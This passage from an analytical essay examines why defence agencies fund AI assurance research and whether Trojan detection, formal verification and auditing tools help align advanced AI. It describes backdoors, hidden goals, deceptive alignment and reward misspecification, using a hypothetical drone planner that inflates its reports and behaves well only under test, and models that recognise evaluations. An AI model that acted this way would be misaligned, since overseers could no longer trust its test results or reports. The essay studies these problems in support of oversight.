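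| AI Quantified (2024) | Nobody can guarantee what a model can do | Nobody | Predictions within 5 per cent of test results |
| SABER (2025) | Attacks on battlefield AI are untested | Enemy | Effect, speed and cost of the red team's attacks |
| AI Forge (2026) | Goals differ from what operators intend, among other failures | The system itself, enemies and others | No numerical target for the work on goals |

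Defence agencies don't fund AI safety only to defeat enemies, as a simpler theory would claim, because enemies cause the central failure in only three of the eight. Assured Autonomy, which dealt with learned components that certifiers couldn't approve, would be another "nobody" row, as would CLARA, which DARPA launched in February 2026. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that DARPA sees the problem as the weak assurance of systems built mainly on machine learning, and wants to combine machine learning with automated reasoning that can prove its conclusions.

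All eight programmes address a failure that matters to a military or intelligence mission, as the claim predicts. But this is weak evidence, because a manager who chose a topic out of curiosity would still have to justify it by its value to the mission. Suppose a solicitation names a military need 98 per cent of the time when the mission drove the choice of topic, and 90 per cent of the time when it didn't. Each solicitation that names one multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. Eight of them would roughly double the odds, which would raise the probability of the claim from 50 per cent to about 66 per cent.

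The timing in the second-to-last column is more informative. None of the seven programmes before 2026 made a system's own goals its central problem. However, the table includes only a selection of well-known programmes and no rejected proposals.

### What the published counts can tell

Researchers have tried to count what the Pentagon spends on AI, mostly through keyword searches. In 2021, Margarita Konaev and Husanjot Chahal of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported results from the center's study of military research budgets. Only 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (about 2 per cent) and 11 of 287 related to AI (about 4 per cent) mentioned trust.

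Those figures suggest that few projects treated trust as a subject of its own. But a project on fog could improve reliability without using the word "trust", and another could mention trust only in its introduction. The counts also give each component the same weight regardless of its cost, and they leave out classified research.

In 2024, Jacob Larson and colleagues at the Brookings Institution searched federal contracts for the term "artificial intelligence". The potential value of the Pentagon contracts they found had risen from $269 million in August 2022 to about $4.3 billion a year later. Potential value is a maximum that the department may never spend, and the figures don't separate safety research from other work.

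CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory instead classified published research, and estimated that about 2 per cent of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, broadly defined. So a small share of safety research in a defence budget might only reflect a small field. Testing the claim about missions would require classifying both defence and civilian funders' projects by the cause of the failure they address.

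Current budgets are far larger for buying AI than for studying its failures. Senator Joni Ernst said in May 2026 that the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group was going from $225 million to $55 billion in fiscal 2027, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. A Pentagon release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* puts AI Forge at $40 million. The first sum is about 1,375 times the second, but most armies spend far more on equipment than on research into any one problem with it.

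### Matching an algorithm to a surgeon

In the Moment looks like a problem for the claim because DARPA used the word "alignment" for its aim, and no enemy was involved. The subject was triage, in which medics decide which casualties to treat first. Experts often disagree about such choices, so testers have no correct answer to compare an algorithm with. DARPA nevertheless wanted algorithms that could make them with no human in the loop. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022) sets out the method:

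1. Evaluators put hard choices to a small group of trusted experts, perhaps three to five people.
2. From the answers, researchers estimate each person's attributes, such as how much risk they accept or whether they settle for an option that is good enough.
3. They put the same choices to the algorithm and estimate its attributes too.
4. They compute an alignment score, normally from 0 to 1, for how closely it matches the experts.
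5. They tune the algorithm to match the group in the first phase and one particular person in the second.

If three surgeons score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 for risk tolerance, an algorithm tuned to their average, 0.43, would not decide the way any of them would. DARPA anticipated this problem and asked teams to explain how their scores would work for a group that split into clusters.

The main test was whether triage professionals, without being told which algorithm was which, would rather delegate to the tuned one than to a version without the human attributes. DARPA wanted them to prefer the tuned version 60 per cent of the time in the first phase, a modest target because people with no preference would choose it half the time. The target for the second phase is 85 per cent in a table but 80 per cent in the text.

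The mission explains why DARPA wanted this research. The department hopes to hand algorithms decisions that its people make under pressure, and DARPA considered fielding such algorithms "untenable" without a rigorous way to assess them. It also objected to copying the approach used for self-driving cars, whose developers fix the objectives during training, because a commander's intent and the rules of engagement can change during an operation.

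But In the Moment deals mostly with whose judgement an algorithm should follow. DARPA (2025) told small businesses, "We need to understand what to align to." An algorithm would get a perfect score if it answered every test question as the chosen surgeon did, even if it then acted differently in a field hospital. The programme is therefore less of an exception than its vocabulary makes it seem.

The DARPA program was still running in 2026. The agency had planned to move on to mass-casualty triage, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a second phase that extends the work to cybersecurity, where people also have to weigh competing aims.

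### Ethical scores and guaranteed abilities

ASIMOV pays for ways to measure the ethics of autonomous weapons, and for no weapons. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) asks teams to break the Pentagon's five ethical principles into things a computer can measure. They then generate simulated targeting scenarios, and score how ethically difficult each one is and how well a weapon's software handles it. (The principles are evidently easy to confuse. An example table in the solicitation puts the ability to deactivate a system under "reliable" instead of "governable".)

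In the first year, DARPA required a team's benchmark to be able to score 80 per cent of scenarios and to be repeatable 68 per cent of the time. Both targets rise to 95 per cent in the second year. In DARPA's worked example, repeatability is the share of similar scenarios that get the same score, so a benchmark that gave every scenario the highest score would be perfectly repeatable. The formal definition avoids this by counting only correct scores, but someone then has to decide which ethical scores are correct.

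One part of ASIMOV comes close to alignment research. DARPA wants "test ports" that show a weapon's intermediate reasoning as well as its final decision. Two weapons that chose the same target could then get different scores if one had ignored a no-strike list and avoided the listed targets only by luck. Weapons are judged against military doctrine, the law of war and the commander's intent, so a weapon's objectives affect its score when they depart from those standards.

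DARPA (2024) announced seven ASIMOV contracts in December 2024. The solicitation described two one-year phases, so the programme would finish around the end of 2026 if it kept to schedule.

AI Quantified has an even looser connection with combat. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) starts from the view that no method can yet guarantee what an AI system can do, or determine when and why an ability will fail to appear. Teams look for mathematics that predicts a model's results on questions it hasn't been asked. If a model scores 80 on a new kind of logic question, the prediction should fall between 76 and 84. Later work is supposed to predict which kind of model will suit a whole class of problems.

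DARPA's mission gives it a reason to fund such guarantees, but health agencies have much the same reason, since a hospital would want them as much as an army would. The programme also concerns what models can do on tests, not whether they behave the same way in use.

The research institute SRI International received an award under the programme on 15 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports a $3.7 million contract to evaluate the results. The programme has two 18-month phases, which would take it into 2028.

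### A defence programme that names misaligned goals

DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university researchers, is the strongest evidence against the view that defence agencies overlook misaligned goals. DARPA published it in June 2026 with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the NIST centre that tests commercial models. It attributes many AI failures to two kinds of mistakes of intent. In goal misspecification, the reward doesn't capture what people want, as with the planner that inflated its reports. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns something that works in training but goes badly wrong in a new situation.

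Another challenge is to build secure sandboxes on the assumption that the agent inside can't be trusted, because its "learned goals diverge from operator intent" or its behaviour on long tasks is unpredictable. DARPA also warns that capable agents can learn that they are being tested and exploit it, so the list covers the drone's planner that behaves well only in trials.

Supporters of the mission explanation can point to DARPA's justification for this research. DARPA says that AI is entering "warfighting functions", and its section on control is subtitled "Ensuring Reliable Performance". On their account, the Pentagon began to count misaligned goals as a safety problem when it came to depend on agents. DARPA also says that private industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. This claim is only partly convincing, since AI companies have done a good deal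 of the published research on interpretability and on models that behave differently when tested.

The programme's history supports another explanation, because its broad topics came from the White House and some of the detail may have come from AI companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had already told DARPA to start a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Eight frontier AI companies then met officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies in January 2026 to agree on the challenges. The Hugging Face break-in can't have prompted the meeting or the guide, because it happened after both.

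It isn't yet clear how much research AI Forge will fund on AI systems' goals. In a letter reprinted in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, programme manager Matthew Marge offers $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to a year. The whole $40 million would pay for between 13 and 53 projects of those sizes. In August 2026 the forum's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges and no active projects. By then DARPA had named misaligned goals as a problem but had not shown that it would spend much on research into them.

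### Funders without a battlefield

NSF had begun funding similar research in 2023 through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It excluded proposals that improved safety only by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy. A defence buyer might well have accepted those. NSF's job is to support science, and no NSF operation fails when a model misbehaves, so the mission claim explains little about why it chose the topic. Interest from outside funders is a more natural explanation. The solicitation's last deadline was in January 2024, but research grants usually run for several years.

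Britain's AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from government, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, and the first grants went to about 60 projects in eight countries. The institute's remit already included loss of human control, so the project is consistent with the claim that the security framing explains which research gets funded, but that claim doesn't explain why the remit included loss of control.

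ARIA, a British research funder modelled partly on DARPA, gives its programme directors much the same freedom as DARPA gives its managers, but it does not serve a military. In 2024 it launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The plan was for an AI system to propose a course of action with a mathematical proof that it kept risks within agreed limits, and for a separate program to check the proof. The proof would be only as reliable as the model of the world it was based on. ARIA later dropped a plan for a separate laboratory to build the AI and put more effort into the mathematical tools.

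The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee is a difficult case for a different reason. Its remit covers AI more advanced than any now in use, including artificial general intelligence, and how people would keep control of it, but the committee doesn't fund research. Congress ordered the department to set it up by 1 April 2026, in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, so it's too early to tell what the department would do with the responsibility.

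### Other reasons for the same choices

Timing explains well why DARPA's early programmes did not focus on misaligned goals. When DARPA designed GARD and In the Moment, few people were using AI agents for anything important. But language models were in wide use by the time it wrote ASIMOV, AI Quantified and SABER, and none of those made misaligned goals its subject. NSF was already funding work on safety in 2023. Timing probably still explains part of DARPA's delay, because agents that could work for hours without help came later, which fits AI Forge's emphasis on them.

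Difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation either. DARPA invented a measure for triage, where no right answer exists, and another for ethics. Researchers can now also test whether people can find a model's hidden goals. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it, and three succeeded. The objective was planted, but a programme manager could use such a test to answer Heilmeier's eighth question, which asks how success will be checked.

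Contractors may influence which research gets funded more than they seem to, because an agency will find it easier to fund subjects that its usual contractors know. Kitware, for example, has worked on In the Moment, AI Quantified and SABER. But contractors could learn other subjects if the agency funded the work. University researchers had a harder problem, because they lacked access to the most capable models. AI Forge is meant to give them frontier-scale computing and models, which suggests that DARPA also saw the lack of access as an obstacle.

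The case that staffing explains which research gets funded is strongest in Britain. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Dalrymple was already developing the ideas behind Safeguarded AI when ARIA hired him to run it. DARPA's managers have similar freedom to pursue their own ideas, which Joshua Elliott, a manager there until 2023, discusses in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. An alignment researcher managing programs at DARPA might have produced something like AI Forge years earlier.

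Officials may also have doubted that misaligned goals were a real danger, which was reasonable in 2019, when the evidence came mostly from theory and simple games. AI Forge suggests that this doubt has weakened, although a sceptic could still support its work on sandboxes as a defence against hijacked agents.

Taken together, the mission seems to explain how DARPA describes and measures its research better than it explains the choice of topics. People and instructions from above account for the awkward cases at least as well. Several kinds of evidence could change that judgement:

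- Rejected proposals. DARPA's files would show where proposals on misaligned goals failed. If reviewers mostly asked who cared, the mission explanation would gain. If they mostly objected to the exams or doubted that anyone could do the work, measurement or contractors would matter more.
- Changes of manager. The Pentagon's mission stays much the same when a manager leaves. If the topics change with the managers, staffing is doing much of the work.
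- DARPA and ARIA in the same years. They choose programmes in similar ways and have seen the same advances in AI, but only DARPA serves the military. Two agencies are too few for a firm answer, so a good study would add other funders.
- The Pentagon after its committee reports. Congress has given the department responsibility for a danger it didn't choose. If money for research on misaligned goals follows, and civilian funders don't increase theirs at the same time, that would be good evidence for the mission claim.
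- AI Forge's first awards. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so the first revision is due around December 2026. If sandboxes and defences against enemies get nearly all the money, the mission explanation will look better than it does now. If projects on how models acquire their goals get a large share, someone will need to check whether DARPA, the White House or the companies wanted them.

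## Whether defence-funded assurance research helps to align advanced AI

Whatever leads a defence agency to fund a project, alignment researchers may be able to use the results. A programme manager who worries only about dishonest suppliers could still pay for the tool that later finds a misaligned goal. The argument that defence-funded assurance research helps to align advanced AI has four premises:

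1. Planted Trojans and misaligned goals have enough technical structure in common that methods for one work on the other.
2. The methods work on frontier models as well as on small networks.
3. The results are public, and alignment researchers use them.
4. Defence money adds to the work on alignment and doesn't draw people away from it.

If each of the four premises were 70 per cent likely and independent of the others, the probability that all four are true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. That is a little too pessimistic, because each premise can be partly true, and a method that finds some misaligned goals is better than no method.

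### Triggers that someone planted and goals that nobody did

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set out what the two problems share. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and studied Trojans as an analogy for deceptive alignment. In deceptive alignment, an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees subtle signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. The drone's planner that behaves well only under test is a simple case. The researchers describe the problem as a game:

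1. An attacker chooses a function f, such as a planner that always follows orders.
2. Chance picks a trigger from the inputs the planner might meet.
3. The attacker builds an altered function f* that behaves differently on the trigger but disagrees with f on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A defender gets either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to work out which.

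If the defender has unlimited computing power, the chance of a mistake is roughly d × ε, ignoring a constant factor, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns of answers a class of functions can produce. If d is a million and ε is one in a billion, the defender would go wrong about once in a thousand games. But real defenders have limited computing power, and under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a program so well that no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing.

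Christiano and colleagues point out a flaw in their own analogy. In their game, the attacker's plan has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defence depends on that restriction. When ordinary training produces deceptive behaviour, nobody chooses the trigger, which instead arises from the training data and the model's design. One successful defence in the game repeatedly learns from samples of the suspect function's answers and takes a vote among the results. They find this unsatisfying for alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the bad behaviour in the first place.

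The intelligence agencies' TrojAI programme studied hidden triggers in AI models. Reese and colleagues report that one of its most successful methods for working with little data trained "student" models to imitate the suspect model and looked for discrepancies. This method may be much less useful against misaligned goals.

The alignment problem is easier in one respect, though. TrojAI's detectors had to work without the training data, but a company checking its own frontier model has that data and a record of the whole training process. These may be enough to find a trigger even in a scrambled model.

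Alignment researchers have also measured how well investigators find hidden behaviour that has no simple trigger. Anthropic's 2025 exercise with a planted objective relied on human teams, who cannot repeat it once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator instead. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from fictional documents that described the behaviour. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

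| | TrojAI | *AuditBench* | A goal that nobody planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is hidden | A response to a trigger | One of 14 behaviours | Unknown |
| Who put it there | The testers | The researchers | Nobody |
| What the investigator must find | Whether the model has a Trojan | What the behaviour is | Whether there is a goal, and what it is |
| How anyone checks the answer | Testers' records | Researchers' records | No such record exists |

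The investigator questioned each model, sometimes with extra tools, and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised the figure to 58 per cent.

Tools that read a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but they did worse than the best prompting tools. In one group of models, the investigator found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a tool that splits the model's activity into features people can interpret, and 15 with the best prompting tools. On the models that were hardest to audit, success averaged 22 per cent, and the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone. An auditor of a real model would be in an even weaker position, because they would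 have ten suspicions and no record of which one was right.

Those results already depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this sort may leave a small, readable trace, which would make their models easier to audit than one whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. Several other things change when nobody planted the behaviour:

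- The search has no target. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that searching for a trigger that produces a specific response requires prior knowledge of both, which real defenders lack. A misaligned goal may have no fixed trigger or response at all.
- The behaviour may be unreliable. Attackers usually want a trigger that works nearly every time, but ordinary training has no reason to produce one. TrojAI's testers took four detectors with perfect scores on one set of language models and tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. Performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly guessing. On a different set of models, which answered questions about a text, most detectors lost little.
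- The model may have nothing to hide. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes probes that detected planted "sleeper agents" with scores above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. Such probes assume that a deceptive model represents its true goal separately from what it professes. A "fanatic" that simply holds the bad goal would show no such conflict.

Some experiments come closer to misalignment that nobody planted. Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models also became misaligned on unrelated subjects. The researchers had planted the insecure code but not this broader misalignment. If a Trojan detector could pick out such models, that would be better evidence that planted and unplanted misbehaviour share structure than another good score on planted triggers.

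### Proofs for frontier models

A mathematical proof could cover a planner's behaviour whether or not the planner recognised a test. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of dangerous systems to provide something like this. Their proposal, which includes the approach of Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, is close to the tradition of aircraft certification, and they argue that the most capable AI should meet standards at least as strict. It has three parts, which would apply to the drone as follows:

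- A world model describes mathematically how the drone's actions affect its surroundings, including uncertainty about wind and position.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. For example, the chance of crossing the border must stay below one in a million per flight.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the risk, that other people can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare today's AI testing with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent. They accept that tests can support numerical claims, but argue that this is difficult when a system can spot features unique to the test.

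Critics usually object that a proof moves the difficulty into the world model, and even *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which is sympathetic to formal methods, gives a similar warning. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that nobody has the data to model the physical world well enough for the strong guarantees that some advocates want. The proposal addresses this by making the world model deliberately pessimistic where it is uncertain. That works for wind, but if the model allows for gusts that could carry the drone two kilometres, the drone must stay at least that far from the border and may find fewer launchers. For the planner's reports, the world model would need to describe what is on the ground, but the army doesn't have that information yet and sent the drone to collect it.

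Later work gives little sign that such proofs will soon cover whole frontier models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current methods could not give strong assurance about how these models behave. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a theoretical limit: any fixed and sound proof system, however much computing power it has, will fail to certify some cases that contain more information than it can describe. This limit matters less in practice, because engineers don't need a verifier that handles every possible system and can choose designs that are simple enough to check.

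Proofs about the software around a model look more promising. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that formal verification will secure many vulnerable components but not remove all risk, and suggests that AI coding agents could make it much cheaper. Verified isolation software might have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to reach Hugging Face, though it wouldn't have changed what they were trying to do.

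The tools for finding Trojans have a different problem with scale. Reese and colleagues list reasoning models, AI agents and models with more than seven billion weights among the areas TrojAI left for later research. *AuditBench* tested a model ten times that size, but its best tool missed the hidden behaviour in about two in five runs.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

Several research groups have measured whether language models distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. In every one, given a test prompt and a deployment prompt, a simple classifier using the best layer could tell which was which more than 70 per cent of the time. This is well above chance but far from perfect, and it shows that the information is present in the models, not that they act on it.

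*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also cites a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own words indicated that it recognised alignment tests in particular and often understood their exact purpose.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews more recent results on whether models recognise tests. One study found that this ability grows with model size. Another found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. A third found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. So recognition doesn't by itself make a test worthless, but an evaluator who sees good behaviour may be unable to tell which of these abilities a model has. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed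 to recognise the evaluation.

Alignment research has produced a partial remedy. Tim Tian Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during them as it did with real users. Military testers could try the same approach on a language model if the supplier gave them access to the weights. They would still need a way to confirm that the adjusted model behaved as it would in the field.

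### Citations, tools and people

IARPA published TrojAI's models, and NIST ran a public leaderboard for detectors. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that they involved outside researchers less than they had hoped, but researchers have used the models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), for example, evaluates a simple detector on TrojAI's data and on models from a 2022 competition. Mantas Mazeika, who organised that competition, later worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. His involvement suggests that AI safety researchers find Trojans useful to study and would have studied them without IARPA.

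TrojAI's results are harder to find in alignment research itself. Neither *AuditBench* nor the paper by Christiano and colleagues cites the programme's datasets or reports. Alignment researchers have mostly made their own models with hidden behaviour. TrojAI has itself borrowed from alignment research. Its final report cites Anthropic's work on sleeper agents, and one of its experiments used a Llama model from a competition at ETH Zurich.

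One tool did move from defence-funded research into AI safety research. A team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which helped to test TrojAI's detectors, built a program that turns a reconstructed trigger into a picture people can recognise. The team entered it in a 2024 interpretability competition run by Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, and colleagues, where it had the second-highest average recognition rate. In a survey, 92 per cent of people identified a clownfish trigger from the program's pictures, but only 5 per cent identified a wood-grain texture.

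The movement of people is easier to see. Clark Barrett, who helped to develop the Reluplex verifier, and Sanjit Seshia, who worked on Boeing's taxiing network for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Aleksander Madry, whose group gave adversarial robustness its standard min-max form, led OpenAI's Preparedness team from 2023 to 2024. Paul Christiano moved the other way, from the Alignment Research Center to NIST's safety institute in 2024. These careers show that people take expertise from one field to another, but university researchers usually have several funders, so it is unclear how much of that expertise defence money paid for.

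Future results may be less open. TrojAI studied models that its testers had built for the research, so publishing them revealed little sensitive information. SABER attacks the kinds of vehicle and drone that the armed forces use, and DARPA would have good reason to keep a working attack secret. Alignment researchers would then benefit only if DARPA released the general method without the details.

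### Extra money or a new label

DARPA's budget wouldn't pass to alignment researchers if the agency cancelled a robustness programme, so defence funding probably takes little money from alignment. Skilled people are scarcer. Suppose a programme employs 20 researchers for a year. Let t be the value of a year of their work to alignment, as a share of what a year of direct alignment research would be worth. Let d be the share of them who would otherwise have worked on alignment. The net gain to alignment, in researcher-years, is

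20 × (t − d).

Suppose a defence programme funds 20 researcher-years of assurance work, and 10% of that work helps with alignment. If 5% of the researchers' time would otherwise have gone to alignment, the field gains one researcher-year. If 20% would have, it loses two. Nobody seems to have measured either percentage. A programme that brings in aircraft engineers who had never considered alignment would divert little time from it, while one that hires from the few groups that study models' internal activity could divert a lot.

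Money can also fail to add anything if researchers put a safety label on work that makes AI more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a version of this problem in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. The study, led from the Center for AI Safety, worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense.
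2. They combined each model's scores into one capabilities score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured about 71 per cent.
3. They compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is now the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of two adjacent models, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. The researchers treated anything below 40 per cent as low. For image recognisers, they used separate sets of models and measured capability by accuracy on a standard set of photographs.

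| Benchmark | What a better score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | Answers closer to human preferences ("alignment") | 78.7% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Fewer errors on difficult natural photographs | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | More resistance to deliberate pixel changes | −41.8% |
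| GCG | More resistance to computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A developer could therefore raise those scores just by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

The study compares benchmarks rather than grants and doesn't cover Trojans, but it is more favourable to defence-funded research than its title might suggest. Resistance to deliberate pixel changes, the main subject of GARD, was not a by-product of capability, whereas scores on the best-known measures of "alignment" largely were. Performance on difficult natural photographs, which are closer to the drone's failure in fog, correlated almost perfectly with capability. A programme on fog could therefore report large safety gains that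 ordinary progress in capability would have brought anyway.

Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes describe capability work as safety work to win grants, though they don't measure how often. A defence agency might not mind, because it would still get a recogniser that makes fewer mistakes. An agency's labels can mislead too. For example, a high "alignment score" in DARPA's In the Moment programme doesn't mean that an algorithm has the intended goals.

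Later research has complicated the study's findings:

- Correlations from a few models can be unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents. One safety measure's correlation with a knowledge test was 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across twenty. *Safetywashing* used 26 chat models, which is better but still not many.
- Benchmarks with the same label may measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks. Those for a given capability mostly ranked models alike, but those labelled refusal, safety detection or bias often disagreed, with some correlations below zero. The cause could be that such concepts have several parts, and not that the benchmarks are bad.
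- More capability can make a model less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which someone could judge worse than GPT-2 because it is capable of harmful output, such as help with weapon design, that GPT-2 couldn't produce. *Safetywashing* found this pattern as well, with correlations below −80 per cent on benchmarks that reward a lack of knowledge about weapons.

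*Frontier Lag* (2026) has since adapted the study's general approach to examine misleading claims about what models can do. Someone could also adapt it for defence programmes, by checking whether each programme's measure of success improves when researchers simply use a more capable model. AI Quantified and AI Forge would be good programmes to check first, since both involve current general-purpose models.

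### Whether better assurance speeds up deployment

Someone could accept all four premises and still object that assurance research makes armed forces deploy AI sooner and in more dangerous roles. The agencies' own aims give this objection some support. IARPA extended TrojAI to removing Trojans partly so that organisations could deploy models despite earlier tampering, and the Pentagon argued in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI that trust gets AI into use sooner.

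Assurance research reduces the expected number of serious failures only if it cuts the failure rate by a larger factor than it increases deployment. If an army would field 100 AI systems without the research, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year, it should expect two failures that year. If the research halves the risk per system but persuades commanders to field 300, the army should expect three. If systems can recognise tests and the results mislead commanders, deployment could grow without any fall in the failure rate.

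The usual reply is that deployment will come anyway. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy supports this view, since Hegseth judged moving too slowly to be riskier than imperfect alignment. If officials are going to field 300 systems whatever the evidence, halving the risk of failure prevents three of the six expected failures. Assurance can also slow deployment, because honest testing sometimes shows that a system isn't ready. Britain's rules forbid the Ministry of Defence to adopt AI where problems with assurance create too much risk.

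However, people who promise an agency that assurance will speed up a system's adoption can't also tell critics that its adoption doesn't depend on assurance. The tell-the-critics claim is strongest for systems that commanders have already decided to field, such as software for routine reports. It is weak for a weapon or an autonomous agent whose approval depends on test results. In those cases, the research does least harm if someone other than the buyer sets the standard in advance, so that better evidence can lead to refusal as well as approval.

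### The drone's five failures

Assurance research helps much more with some of the drone's failures than with others. In order, from most to least:

- Fog. The army would gain a good deal from foggy test flights and training photographs, and from a monitor that warns analysts when the camera can't see clearly. Alignment would gain very little, because a recogniser that reads foggy images correctly is mainly a more capable recogniser.
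- Painted patch. GARD's tools and adversarial training help, although no defence is complete. This work also has some value for alignment. Developers often train an AI system with a second network that scores its behaviour, and the system may discover outputs that earn high scores without being good. A scoring network that resists manipulation would make that harder.
- Planted trigger. TrojAI's detectors could help, because the recogniser is a fairly small model and a yellow square is a familiar kind of trigger. If the army could also inspect the supplier's training data, its chances would improve.
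- Inflated reports. A hazard analysis of the scoring rule could catch the fault before training, and patrols could check a random sample of the reports afterwards. Proofs and robustness training don't help if they take the faulty rule as the definition of success.
- Good behaviour only under test. Assurance research mostly limits the damage here. A verified monitor can keep the planner on the right side of the border, and checks on real flights may eventually expose it. Trojan detectors might find the behaviour if it depends on something like a simple trigger. To learn what the planner is trying to do, the army would need the methods that alignment researchers are still developing, and those miss many hidden behaviours even when someone has planted them.
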